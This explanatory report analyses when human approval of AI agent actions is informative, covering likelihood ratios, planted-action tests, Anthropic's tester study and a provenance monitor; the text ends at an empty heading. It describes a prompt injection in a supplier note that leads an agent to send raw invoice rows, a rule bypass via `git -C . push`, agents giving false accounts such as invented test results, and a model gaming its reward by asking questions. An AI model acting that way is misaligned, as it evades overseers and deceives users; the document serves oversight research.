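# When Human Approval of an AI's Actions Is Informative and When It Is Empty

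## What an approval step does and how its information is measured

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to act on someone's behalf. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, chooses the next action and requests it through what programmers call a tool call. Ordinary software then carries out the action by running a command, changing a file, sending a message or making a payment. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents in much the same way. Because the model only requests actions, the software can wait for a person to allow or refuse an action before carrying it out. A point where it waits is called an approval step, and waiting before every action is called per-action approval.

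Approval steps exist because a model can misread its instructions or follow hostile text on a web page it was only supposed to read, and some mistakes, such as deleting a database, are hard to undo. Whether the person's "yes" carries any information about the action is a separate question that can be answered with a number.

When a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, to fix a bug, the agent might edit some files and then propose to run the project's tests. In Manual mode, it stops and shows a prompt, which Anthropic reproduces in its documentation. The prompt contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`), a line stating that the command requires approval, and four possible answers. The developer can say yes, say yes and stop further questions about commands that begin with `npm test`, say yes and switch to an automatic mode, or say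 no. The second answer saves a rule that also applies in later sessions on the same project. If the developer says no and gives a reason, the model receives the reason and continues working. A no without a reason normally ends the agent's turn.

In the automatic mode, a second AI model, a classifier, reviews actions instead of the person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that this mode would be the default for most subscribers from August 2026, and Anthropic has since made it the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Claude Code still prompts people when they choose Manual mode, when they have written a rule that requires a prompt, when the agent presents a plan, or when the classifier has blocked the agent several times. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

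### How approval steps differ

The `npm test` prompt is one of many approval designs. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plug-ins as of April 2026, and found approval during a task in 15 of the 21 products. Five of the features it recorded affect how informative an approval can be.

| Feature | Variants in the survey |
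|---|---|
| Object of the approval | A single command or tool call; a batch of related calls; a change to a file; a whole plan; a wider permission |
| Grain | Per command; per tool call; per plan or checkpoint; once per session; finer or coarser with estimated risk |
| Trigger | Every action; any action that leaves a sandbox (a sealed-off working area); a match with a list of dangerous patterns; a high risk estimate; the user's own rules; low confidence on the agent's part |
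| Answers on offer | Allow or deny; allow and remember; approve, edit or reject; approve with comments; graded levels of permission |
| Information on display | A bare "allow this?"; the raw command; the command with an explanation of its risk; a comparison of the old and new file; an abstract plan; a summary that opens into detail |

File comparisons and plans give the approver the most evidence, but Wang and colleagues found them attached to file edits and plan approvals, which are less common. The typical request concerns one command and shows one line of raw text, so people tend to have the least evidence for the requests they answer most often.

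With the "allow and remember" answer, the most common variant among the products, one click also authorises later actions that nobody looks at, so the number of clicks no longer matches the number of approved actions. Assessing an existing approval step therefore starts with finding out which actions reach a person at all. The setting's label may not be a reliable guide. When Michael and Roesner tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026, they set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", and the chatbot created an email draft without asking. An AI reviewer had apparently approved the action without notifying the user, who could turn the reviewer off only by blocking the tool. The chatbot may behave differently now, but checking takes little effort.

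### Stopping an action and shaping later ones

An approval step can stop an AI from acting now. It can also shape what the AI does later, if the developer trains the model on people's answers.

An approval step can stop an action only if the software holds the action back. An instruction such as "ask me before you delete anything" affects what the model tries to do but doesn't prevent the deletion. Anthropic makes this distinction for Claude Code, where the program, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Even an enforced rule blocks only the commands that match it. For example, a rule that blocks commands beginning with `git push` (which uploads code to a shared server) doesn't match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing.

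*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) compared shaping, which works through rewards, with stopping in agents learning three Atari games. For the first four and a half hours, a human watched every frame. Whenever the agent chose a move that counted as a catastrophe, the human substituted a safe move and the agent received a penalty. After that, a classifier trained to imitate the human's decisions took over the blocking. The comparison agent was penalized for catastrophic moves but not blocked from making them.

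With blocking, catastrophes fell to zero in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, which had more varied ways to die, they fell by a factor of 50 compared with no oversight but did not stop. With penalties alone, catastrophes continued in all three games. The Pong agent kept forgetting how bad the forbidden zone was and had to enter it again to relearn. This forgetting may be specific to small networks of the period, and the researchers had picked catastrophes that a last-moment correction could avert, which favours blocking. But with any network, an agent that learns only from penalties has to do the forbidden thing, or something like it, before it can learn to avoid it.

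Shaping is nonetheless used commercially. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, turns its users' responses into rewards for its model Composer and can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits dropped until the developers changed the reward. An agent's frequent questions are therefore weak evidence of caution, since it may ask them only because doing so raised its reward in training.

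Other methods, such as *MONA* (2025), reward each action according to an overseer's estimate of how much it will help later on. In any such method, the quality of the approvals affects both which actions are stopped and what the AI learns. If an approver says yes to everything, no action is stopped, and the AI learns nothing from the approvals because every action earns the same reward. Approving actions because they look good is worse, since training then produces more actions that only look good.

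### Four numbers

Before an approver can be measured, someone has to write down which actions the approver should refuse. People often disagree about this. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. Without a written standard, an approver who "misses" a bad action may just have a different view of what is risky, and the rates below will partly measure differences of opinion.

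*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people doing programming tasks with an agent, separates three measures of oversight: how well participants thought they had checked the work, what they visibly did to check it (reading code, running tests, asking the agent questions), and whether they found and dealt with a defect that the researchers had put there. Only the third shows whether the oversight worked, because a person can feel careful and do a lot of checking but still miss the defect. The definitions below are all of this third kind.

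- The **base rate** is the share of unacceptable actions among all those put up for approval.
- The **catch rate** is the share of unacceptable actions that the approver refuses.
- The **false refusal rate** is the share of acceptable actions that the approver refuses.
- The **likelihood ratio of an approval** is the chance that an unacceptable action gets approved, divided by the chance that an acceptable one does:

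likelihood ratio = (1 − catch rate) / (1 − false refusal rate)

At a ratio of 1, the reviewer is rubber-stamping: acceptable and unacceptable actions are approved equally often, so approval gives no information about which kind an action is. At 0, no unacceptable action is approved, so any approved action must be acceptable. Doctors use the same ratio to judge how much a negative test result should reassure a patient. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* gives it as (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, where 0 means that a negative result excludes the disease and 1 means that it has no diagnostic value.

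Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a short form, which *Likelihood ratios* sets out for clinicians:

odds of harm after approval = odds of harm before × likelihood ratio

Odds here are the number of harmful cases divided by the number of safe ones. If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, the odds are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99.

### Two reviewers with similar approval rates

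Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful and 990 are safe. Reviewer A refuses 80% of the harmful requests and 5% of the safe ones. Reviewer B refuses 10% of the harmful requests and 3% of the safe ones. The counts in the table are averages, so some are not whole numbers.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 2 | 9 |
| Safe requests approved | 940.5 | 960.3 |
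| Approval rate | 94.3% | 96.9% |
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21 | 0.90 / 0.97 = 0.93 |
| Harmful share of approved actions | 0.21% | 0.93% |

Without review, 1% of the actions carried out would be harmful. A's review lowers this to about 0.2%, or one in 471. B's review lowers it to about 0.9%, or one in 108, which is hardly an improvement. Someone who saw only the approval rates, about 94% for A and 97% for B, would think the two reviewers were nearly equal. (The last two rows look alike only because the base rate is 1%.)

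When harmful requests are rare, nearly all requests are safe, so the approval rate depends mostly on how the reviewer treats safe ones. At a base rate of 1%, raising the catch rate from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point. A and B differ by about 27 approvals per 1,000 requests, and 20 of those are for safe requests.

Reviewers with the same 97% approval rate can have very different likelihood ratios. A reviewer who refuses 30 of 1,000 requests at random has a ratio of 1, while one who refuses all 10 harmful requests and 20 safe ones has a ratio of 0. An approval rate alone therefore can't show whether approval is informative, and this applies to Anthropic's own figure that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. A low approval rate proves no more than a high one. A reviewer who tosses a coin approves half of all requests, and the harmful share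 of those approved stays at 1%. Measuring how informative approval is requires the catch rate and the false refusal rate, but an ordinary approval log contains neither because nobody has marked which requests were harmful.

Refusals can also hold up safe work. Of the roughly 57 requests that reviewer A refuses, 8 are harmful and the rest are safe. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), in which the overseers are AI models, describes an overseer that rejects 99% of errors but also 58% of correct recommendations. The likelihood ratio of its approvals is excellent, about 0.02, but few people would tolerate so many wrong refusals for long. The paper therefore also computes d′, a measure from signal detection theory of how well an overseer tells good from bad, separate from its general readiness to refuse. An overseer who can't tell them apart scores 0; reviewer A would score about 2.5 and reviewer B about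 0.6. The paper also records whether the overseer identifies the actual fault, since a suspicious overseer will reject some errors by chance.

When the base rate changes, the proportion of approved actions that are harmful changes too, but the likelihood ratio stays the same as long as the two rates behind it do. If 100 of the 1,000 requests were harmful, A's approvals would still have a ratio of 0.21, and about 2.3% of the approved actions would be harmful. That is a higher proportion than in the first batch before review, so a good approver reviewing a bad agent's actions can leave more harm than a good agent would cause without an approver.

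Both rates depend on the task as well as the person. Observability is how much the approver can see, when deciding, of what makes an action acceptable or unacceptable. For example, the command `npm test` names a script but doesn't show its contents. Verification asymmetry is the difference in difficulty between producing a piece of work and checking it, and either can be harder. Delay is the time between the approval and the consequences that show whether it was right. Reversibility is the share of an action's harm that people can still undo once they notice it. Repetition is how often the same person has to answer requests, and it is most problematic when nearly every earlier request was fine.

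## Testing an approval step with planted actions

Ordinary approval logs don't mark which requests should have been refused, so a tester can measure an approver's catch rate by adding planted actions. These are requests that look unacceptable but do no harm if approved. The tester knows that each one should be refused and can count how often the approver does so.

Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that the threat was not real. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at one airport. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends the same kind of test for people who oversee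 agents.

### Running the test

The tester first chooses unacceptable actions to plant. Several people should label each candidate, and the tester should drop any they disagree about, since reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* agreed only moderately on which actions were risky. The approver must also be able to recognise the problem from what is on the screen. *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts checked an AI's scores for teaching videos, planted only errors that the experts could verify from the video. If a planted command runs a script and the approval prompt hides its contents, even a careful approver may miss the problem, and the result mostly measures how informative the prompt is.

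Some of the planted actions should be hard to spot. *Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster at the security conference DEF CON 34, lists several subtle kinds: a hidden parameter change, one action substituted for another, an undisclosed side effect, a misleading summary, and a swapped software dependency.

Next, the tester inserts these actions harmlessly among ordinary requests. The simplest way is to change only the text of an approval prompt, so that approving it never runs the displayed command. Someone should then tell the approver what happened, or a developer who thinks they have just deleted a database may start restoring backups.

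Planted actions also have to look genuine. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and 34% of the images had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot the fakes can score well without getting better at finding real weapons. A planted proposal to wipe a database while the agent is fixing the colour of a button would be just as easy to spot, so it is better to base planted actions on the agent's current task.

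The test also needs clean controls, meaning requests the tester has confirmed are acceptable. Without them, an approver who refuses everything unusual gets a perfect score. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that screeners raised the alarm on 0% to 19% of the bags with no planted image. Some of those alarms may have been correct, because finding a real knife produces the same entry in the data. Ordinary requests are imperfect controls for the same reason. In their tests on checked baggage, Hofer and Schwaninger used each bag twice, once with a bomb and once without. With an agent, a tester could pair a command that deletes the project's build folder with one that deletes the folder above it.

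For every planted action and control, the tester records the answer, the time it took, any reason the approver gave, and how many requests the approver had already answered in that session. Some planted actions and some controls should come after fifty or more requests, because a catch rate from the first ten minutes may not hold for the rest of the day. The software should randomize their positions so that the early and late results come from similar people.

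Mitchell and colleagues suggest that approvers who miss planted actions could be given a break, rotated or retrained. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and is subject to Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops working well once it becomes a target. For example, approvers whose pay depends on catching planted actions will learn to recognize them.

### How many planted actions are enough

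If the planted actions are independent of each other, the 95% margin of error on a catch rate is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true catch rate and n is the number of planted actions. With a true catch rate of 50%, 20 planted actions leave about 22 percentage points of uncertainty either way, and 100 leave about 10. An approver who catches 10 out of 20 could therefore have a true rate of 30% or 70%. Halving the margin takes four times as many planted actions.

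The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. It gives a margin of zero for an approver who catches all 20 planted actions, but someone who misses one bad action in seven would still catch all 20 in about one test in twenty. Detecting a decline during a session takes more data than measuring a single rate. With 100 planted actions early in the session and 100 late, the margin on the difference between the two catch rates is about 14 percentage points when both are near 50%.

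Answers from the same person are not independent either. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 participants to judge 12 requests each. Their analysis accounted for the repeated answers because treating all 960 decisions as independent would have overstated its precision. Suppose 20 people judge five planted actions each, and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2. Those 100 answers carry about as much information as 56 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 10 percentage points to 13.

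Scoring individuals takes far more data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. That is enough for a first indication, but a reliability of 0.9, which is preferable when a score can affect someone's job, took 357 images in the first half-year and 728 in the last. The number rose because average scores had climbed towards the maximum, which left little difference between screeners to measure. A developer who answers 50 prompts a day, one of them planted, would need 100 working days to see 100 planted prompts. Most organisations can therefore measure their approval step from pooled answers long before they can rank individual approvers.

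A catch rate for planted actions may also overstate how many real attacks reviewers would catch. Buser and colleagues compared the screeners' scores on planted images with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored higher on planted images also did better in the covert tests, but the overall detection rate in the covert tests was lower, at 79%. Planted actions are therefore better for comparing people, prompts or times of day than for estimating how many real attacks would get through.

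### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

The largest published test of this kind on an AI agent appeared in Anthropic's August 2026 article announcing the new default for Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did.

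Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused. The automatic check, auto mode's classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the check allowed. By subtraction, 137 commands were stopped by both and 110 by neither.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
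| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 commands that the check missed, the testers caught 6, or about 5%. Adding the testers as a second barrier after the check would have raised the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers did worse on these 116 commands than on the rest, perhaps because whatever made the commands hard for the classifier to recognise also made them hard for people.

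Each tester saw only one planted action, so correlated answers from the same tester aren't a problem, and the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. However, this design can't measure how good any individual tester was.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each person had only one planted action, so the two figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start, and Anthropic doesn't give the size of either group. It is still plausible that people refuse less as they see more prompts. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), for instance, found that people who reviewed agent-written code approved more of it as they gained experience.

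### How far the result carries

Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so the likelihood ratio of their approvals can only be estimated. The numerator, the share of unsafe commands they approved, is 1 − 0.136 = 0.864. The denominator, the share of safe commands they approved, is at most 1, so the ratio is at least 0.864. If the testers refused 3% of safe commands, the rate at which Claude Code users refuse real permission prompts, the ratio is 0.864 / 0.97 = 0.89. If they also refused 13.6% of safe commands, the ratio is 1 and their approvals carried no information.

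If one in 100 proposed actions is harmful and the ratio is 0.89, review lowers the harmful share to one in 112 approved actions. With the late-session catch rate of 5%, the ratio is 0.98.

The 0.89 figure is based on the assumptions that the testers treated safe requests as real users do and that nearly everything real users refuse is safe. Applying it to a workplace also requires assuming that real harmful requests are about as easy to spot as the planted ones and that developers are about as attentive as the testers were.

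The last assumption is the most doubtful, because the testers had nothing of their own at risk, and some may have assumed, correctly, that the command would do no damage. Developers with a live database at risk have more reason to read the prompt. But people who know they are being evaluated also have a reason to be careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. The study can't show which of these opposing influences was stronger.

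Some evidence suggests that developers are inattentive with their own projects too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. These are self-reports about habits, so they don't provide a catch rate.

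Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, and the comparison's design favours the classifier. The classifier's only job is to look for dangerous actions, whereas the testers thought they were there to code and hadn't been told to look for anything. The test fairly represents people who meet permission prompts in the middle of a project, but not people whose whole task is to review. Anthropic's earlier engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, concedes that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully.

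The same article reports less favorable figures for the check, which let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted inside the company and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. With only 52 cases, the margin of error on the 17% is about ten percentage points. Combining the 0.4% with each miss rate gives likelihood ratios of about 0.11 for the commands in the August study and 0.17 for the real cases. Both are far below the testers' 0.89.

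*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to evaluate the check independently. It used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not, and the check missed some actions that went too far. The check's high score on clearly dangerous commands doesn't establish how well it handles ambiguous requests. Commenting on the August study on his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but pointed out that the check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

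This doesn't make 13.6% a good estimate for a particular team, but the result is strong evidence that an approval prompt in the middle of other work can fail even when the danger is clearly visible. A team that wants to claim a much better rate for its own approvers should test them.

### The production figures

Anthropic supports the experiment with data from real use. It reported in its earlier article that users approve 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97%, so the share refused fell by more than half. This may reflect growing carelessness, but better agents or a change in who still sees prompts would have the same effect. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study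 of how software practitioners make permission decisions, reports that repeated approval can come from fatigue or pressure to deliver as well as from trust.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. They may well do so, but users can also reject a safe plan because they prefer another library or want a feature added, so neither figure shows how often users catch faults. Separating scrutiny from preference would require planting faults in plans and checking whether users catch them.

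Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and the automatic mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% under the automatic mode. The gap held at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

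These are shares of flagged sessions, and the flagging may have worked differently in the two modes. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful and all 63 flagged. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 automatic ones in total, the harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes had the same number of seriously harmful sessions. These counts are invented, and Anthropic doesn't publish the real ones.

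Users also chose their own mode. Some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise the manual figure however well they reviewed. The model's grades could also contain errors that differ between the modes. Randomly assigning sessions to a mode, reporting harm per session, and having people check a sample of the grades would make the comparison much stronger. The result is compatible with the automatic mode being safer but adds little to the experiment.

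### Independent tests

No independent group has published a repeat of Anthropic's experiment with the same design. Two smaller outside studies measured how often people approve unacceptable actions and how often they approve acceptable ones.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people who don't work in software. In one arm of this preregistered study, 34 participants approved or denied each of 18 actions during a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Eleven actions were part of the assigned task and seven went beyond it. Participants approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task (96 of 238) and 94.1% of the required ones.

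In the study by Hossain and colleagues, 20 of the volunteers saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. Half of their 12 requests were unsafe. They approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the benign ones.

| | Anthropic's testers | Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Yan, approval of every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable actions approved | 86.4% | 55.0% | 40.3% |
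| Acceptable actions approved | 97% (assumed) | 91.7% | 94.1% |
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Unacceptable requests per person | 1 in the whole session | 6 of 12 | 7 of 18 |

Both outside studies found that people let through a large share of unacceptable actions, but neither found approvals as uninformative as those of Anthropic's testers. Sessions in the outside studies were short, unacceptable requests were common, and participants had no task other than judging requests, all of which probably made their approvals more informative. The participants and the actions also differed, so the table can't show which difference mattered most.

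The result can depend heavily on which action is planted. In Yan's study, 30 of 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 7 of 34 approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. A test using only the call would have given a likelihood ratio of about 0.94, and one using only the post about 0.22. The call is arguably harmless, so many participants may have noticed that it went beyond the task and not minded. Reports of a catch rate should therefore include the planted actions. Anthropic's article gives no examples of its dangerous commands.

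*Are You Sure?* (2026) studied a related failure, in which an attacker takes over an agent and uses it to deceive its user. Of 303 participants, 2.7% identified the deception. Recognising a deceptive agent is a different task from refusing a visible action, so this figure doesn't belong in the table.

### Predicting the action before approving it

Sabri proposes a test of whether the approver understands the request. Before approving, the approver types in plain language what they expect the agent to do. The tester compares this prediction with what the agent does rather than with the agent's description, which may be wrong or dishonest. Some requests contain planted misbehaviour and others are clean, and the tester counts how often people flag each kind. Sabri's companion poster describes a pilot in high school computer science classes. Neither poster's abstract reports results.

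Asking for a prediction lets the tester score ordinary requests as well as planted ones, so data builds up faster. If a developer answers 50 prompts a day and has to make a prediction for one in ten, 100 predictions take 20 working days. However, someone has to score the answers, and typing a prediction makes people read more carefully than clicking once does. The test therefore measures approval with a prediction, which may be better than the approval step the team uses every day. Sabri's design compares approval with and without a prediction. It also includes a third version, in which the agent writes the questions the approver must answer, to find out whether a compromised agent could use them to mislead the approver.

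An approver can correctly predict that a command will delete the staging database and then approve it even though nobody wanted the deletion. Planted actions are therefore still needed to test whether people refuse unwanted actions that they understand. An approver can also read every word of the prompt and still predict wrongly. For example, a developer who sees `npm test` might predict that the agent will run the project's tests, when the script behind the command also uploads files to an outside server.

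## Whether the approver can see what makes the action acceptable

The `npm test` prompt doesn't show what the script behind it does, so the approver can't find a hidden upload by reading the prompt more carefully. Missing facts like this set a minimum for the likelihood ratio. Suppose 40% of harmful requests look exactly like safe ones on the approver's screen. The approver will approve those as often as safe requests, so the ratio can't fall below 0.4 even if they refuse every other harmful request. Changing what the approver can see can lower that minimum, but training, rest and motivation can't.

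An approver may be unable to see the fact that determines whether an action is acceptable for any of four reasons, which need different fixes. The request may not show what the action will do, the fact may lie in earlier steps, the description may differ from what runs, or the fact may not appear in anything the approver can see.

### Four gaps in what the approver sees

The text of a command often doesn't reveal its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `cargo build`, an ordinary command that compiles a program. If the program depends on a malicious outside package, the build can read the user's private login key and change their command-line settings, but the approval prompt shows only the build command.

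The same researchers analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Where a report recorded whether the user noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. Unnoticed harm is probably more common than it is in these reports, since people rarely report what they haven't noticed.

One solution is to let the command run but hold back its changes until the user has seen them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that does this. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, the agent itself noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agent to fit its goal, but they stayed on hold, so the user could still reject them. Holding back changes doesn't help if the command has already read a secret and sent it elsewhere, so YoloFS also asks the user before a command opens sensitive files.

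When an action's acceptability depends on earlier steps, a complete description of the action isn't enough. The approver also needs to see the relevant part of the history, as in the invoice example below.

A description can also differ from what runs. The agent often writes the description shown in the approval prompt, so an approver who reads only that relies on the agent's own account. Showing the exact command helps, but what the command does can change after approval. For example, the agent might edit `deploy.sh` after a developer approves running it but before it runs. Hossain and colleagues recommend that the software take the tool, file and recipient from its own records, tie the approval to those exact details, and check again if they change.

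The agent's later account is no more dependable. Among the reports of file misuse that recorded the agent's reaction, 68% described the agent carrying on as if nothing had gone wrong, and 11% described it giving a false account, such as invented test results. People seldom notice tampering with an agent's output. Only 14.1% of the participants in *Are You Sure?* reported anything unusual.

Finally, the approver may not be able to see the deciding fact. A request to delete a test database can describe the deletion accurately and completely without mentioning that a colleague is using the database that afternoon. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, found that practitioners understood agents mainly through outputs, file changes and logs, and were less sure how agents made decisions or used data. If nobody has collected the deciding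 fact, a better layout can't supply it, so someone has to look it up or the request has to go to a person who already knows it.

### A permitted recipient and a forbidden file

In Hossain and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to an external auditor. An attacker has planted instructions in one supplier's note. The agent follows them and copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

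The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. Sending the file is forbidden only because of what the agent built it from. The prompt would have been identical if `report.csv` had contained the totals, so an approver who sees only the prompt can't tell the two requests apart. Opening the attachment would reveal the problem here, but it might not if the user had instead banned data from a particular source, because a list of names doesn't show where it came from.

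The researchers call this a cumulative violation, as opposed to a local one, which is evident from the request itself (a payment to a banned recipient, for instance). To detect cumulative violations, they built a monitor that records what each tool call reads and writes. Whenever the agent creates a file, the monitor gives it the ancestry of everything that went into it:

ancestry of new file ⊇ ancestry of input 1 ∪ ancestry of input 2 ∪ …

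The symbol ⊇ means that the new file's ancestry includes at least everything on the right, so the ancestry of `report.csv` in the example includes the raw invoice rows. A legitimate file of totals would also have those rows in its ancestry, because totals are calculated from them. The monitor therefore also needs a record of whether the agent added up the rows or copied them. It compares the result with the user's original instruction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if its record is incomplete, "unknown".

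### Four screens for the same requests

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens, each used by 20 of the 80 participants, who made 240 of the 960 decisions. One was the conventional prompt, and comparing it with the other three shows how much an approver gains from seeing more. The requests concerned email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some came at the end of workflows with up to 12 steps.

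The conventional screen gave a short description of the action. A second screen added the exact details of the tool call. A third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of every earlier step. The last screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the action's consequence. In the invoice case, it showed a statement directly above the buttons that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor, with links to the supporting events. The approver then had to judge whether the user had forbidden that result.

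| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.60 | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.48 | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.37 | 38.6 s |
| Consequence ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.28 | 33.2 s |

The likelihood ratios, calculated from the two approval rates, fell by more than half from the first screen to the last. Most of the improvement came from adding information, and a smaller part from organising it.

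The effect of organising the information is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true difference under their statistical model, ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it includes zero. The intervals for safe approvals and for participants' understanding of the requests also include zero. The time saved, about five seconds per decision, is only just distinguishable from zero.

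The paper gives no such intervals for the earlier steps, so the margins of error here are rough estimates. Each step from one screen to the next lowered unsafe approvals by 8 to 12 points, with a margin of about 12 points or more even if all the answers were independent. The total drop from the short description to the full log was 22.5 points, with a margin of about 17 points if answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.2. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that showing the instruction and history helps, but weak evidence about any single step.

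The study has other limitations. Its participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and the researchers didn't preregister their analysis, so they describe it as exploratory.

Because half of the requests were unsafe, the results hide a drawback of the more detailed screens. If the same rates held in a workplace where 10 of every 1,000 requests were harmful, people using the ledger would stop about three more harmful requests than people using the short description, but they would also hold up about 58 more safe ones. The figure of 58 is based on a drop of only 7 approvals out of 120 safe requests, which may be due to chance. Reading the evidence definitely took longer, however, and participants rated both detailed screens as much more demanding than the short description.

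Even with the ledger, the best screen, participants approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. That 23% is about the same as the ledger's overall rate, so these violations weren't unusually hard to catch with the ledger, but it gave no advantage over the log. The researchers suspect that one sentence is too short to convey a consequence that passes through several files. With only 30 decisions per screen, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

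### What the monitor can miss

Every consequence statement in the user study was correct. In real use, the monitor must first identify the consequence, and a confident but wrong statement could make the approver less careful. Hossain and colleagues say that a study with deliberately wrong or incomplete statements is still needed.

The researchers tested the monitor separately on 120 scripted violations. It flagged 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It raised false alarms on 5 of 120 matching safe cases. The complete monitor detected 69 of the 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 without its memory of earlier steps. When the researchers removed part of its record of the agent's activity, it detected 51. Software, like a person, can miss violations if nobody records the relevant events.

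The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. With two small language models as agents, blocking cut the number of attack runs that ended in an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs with blocking on. The user study used different tests, so these results don't show that the monitor outperforms a person using the ledger. They do suggest, as the researchers also propose, that the software should block clear violations and send the "unknown" cases to people with a statement of what evidence is missing.

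### Training on what the approver thinks happened

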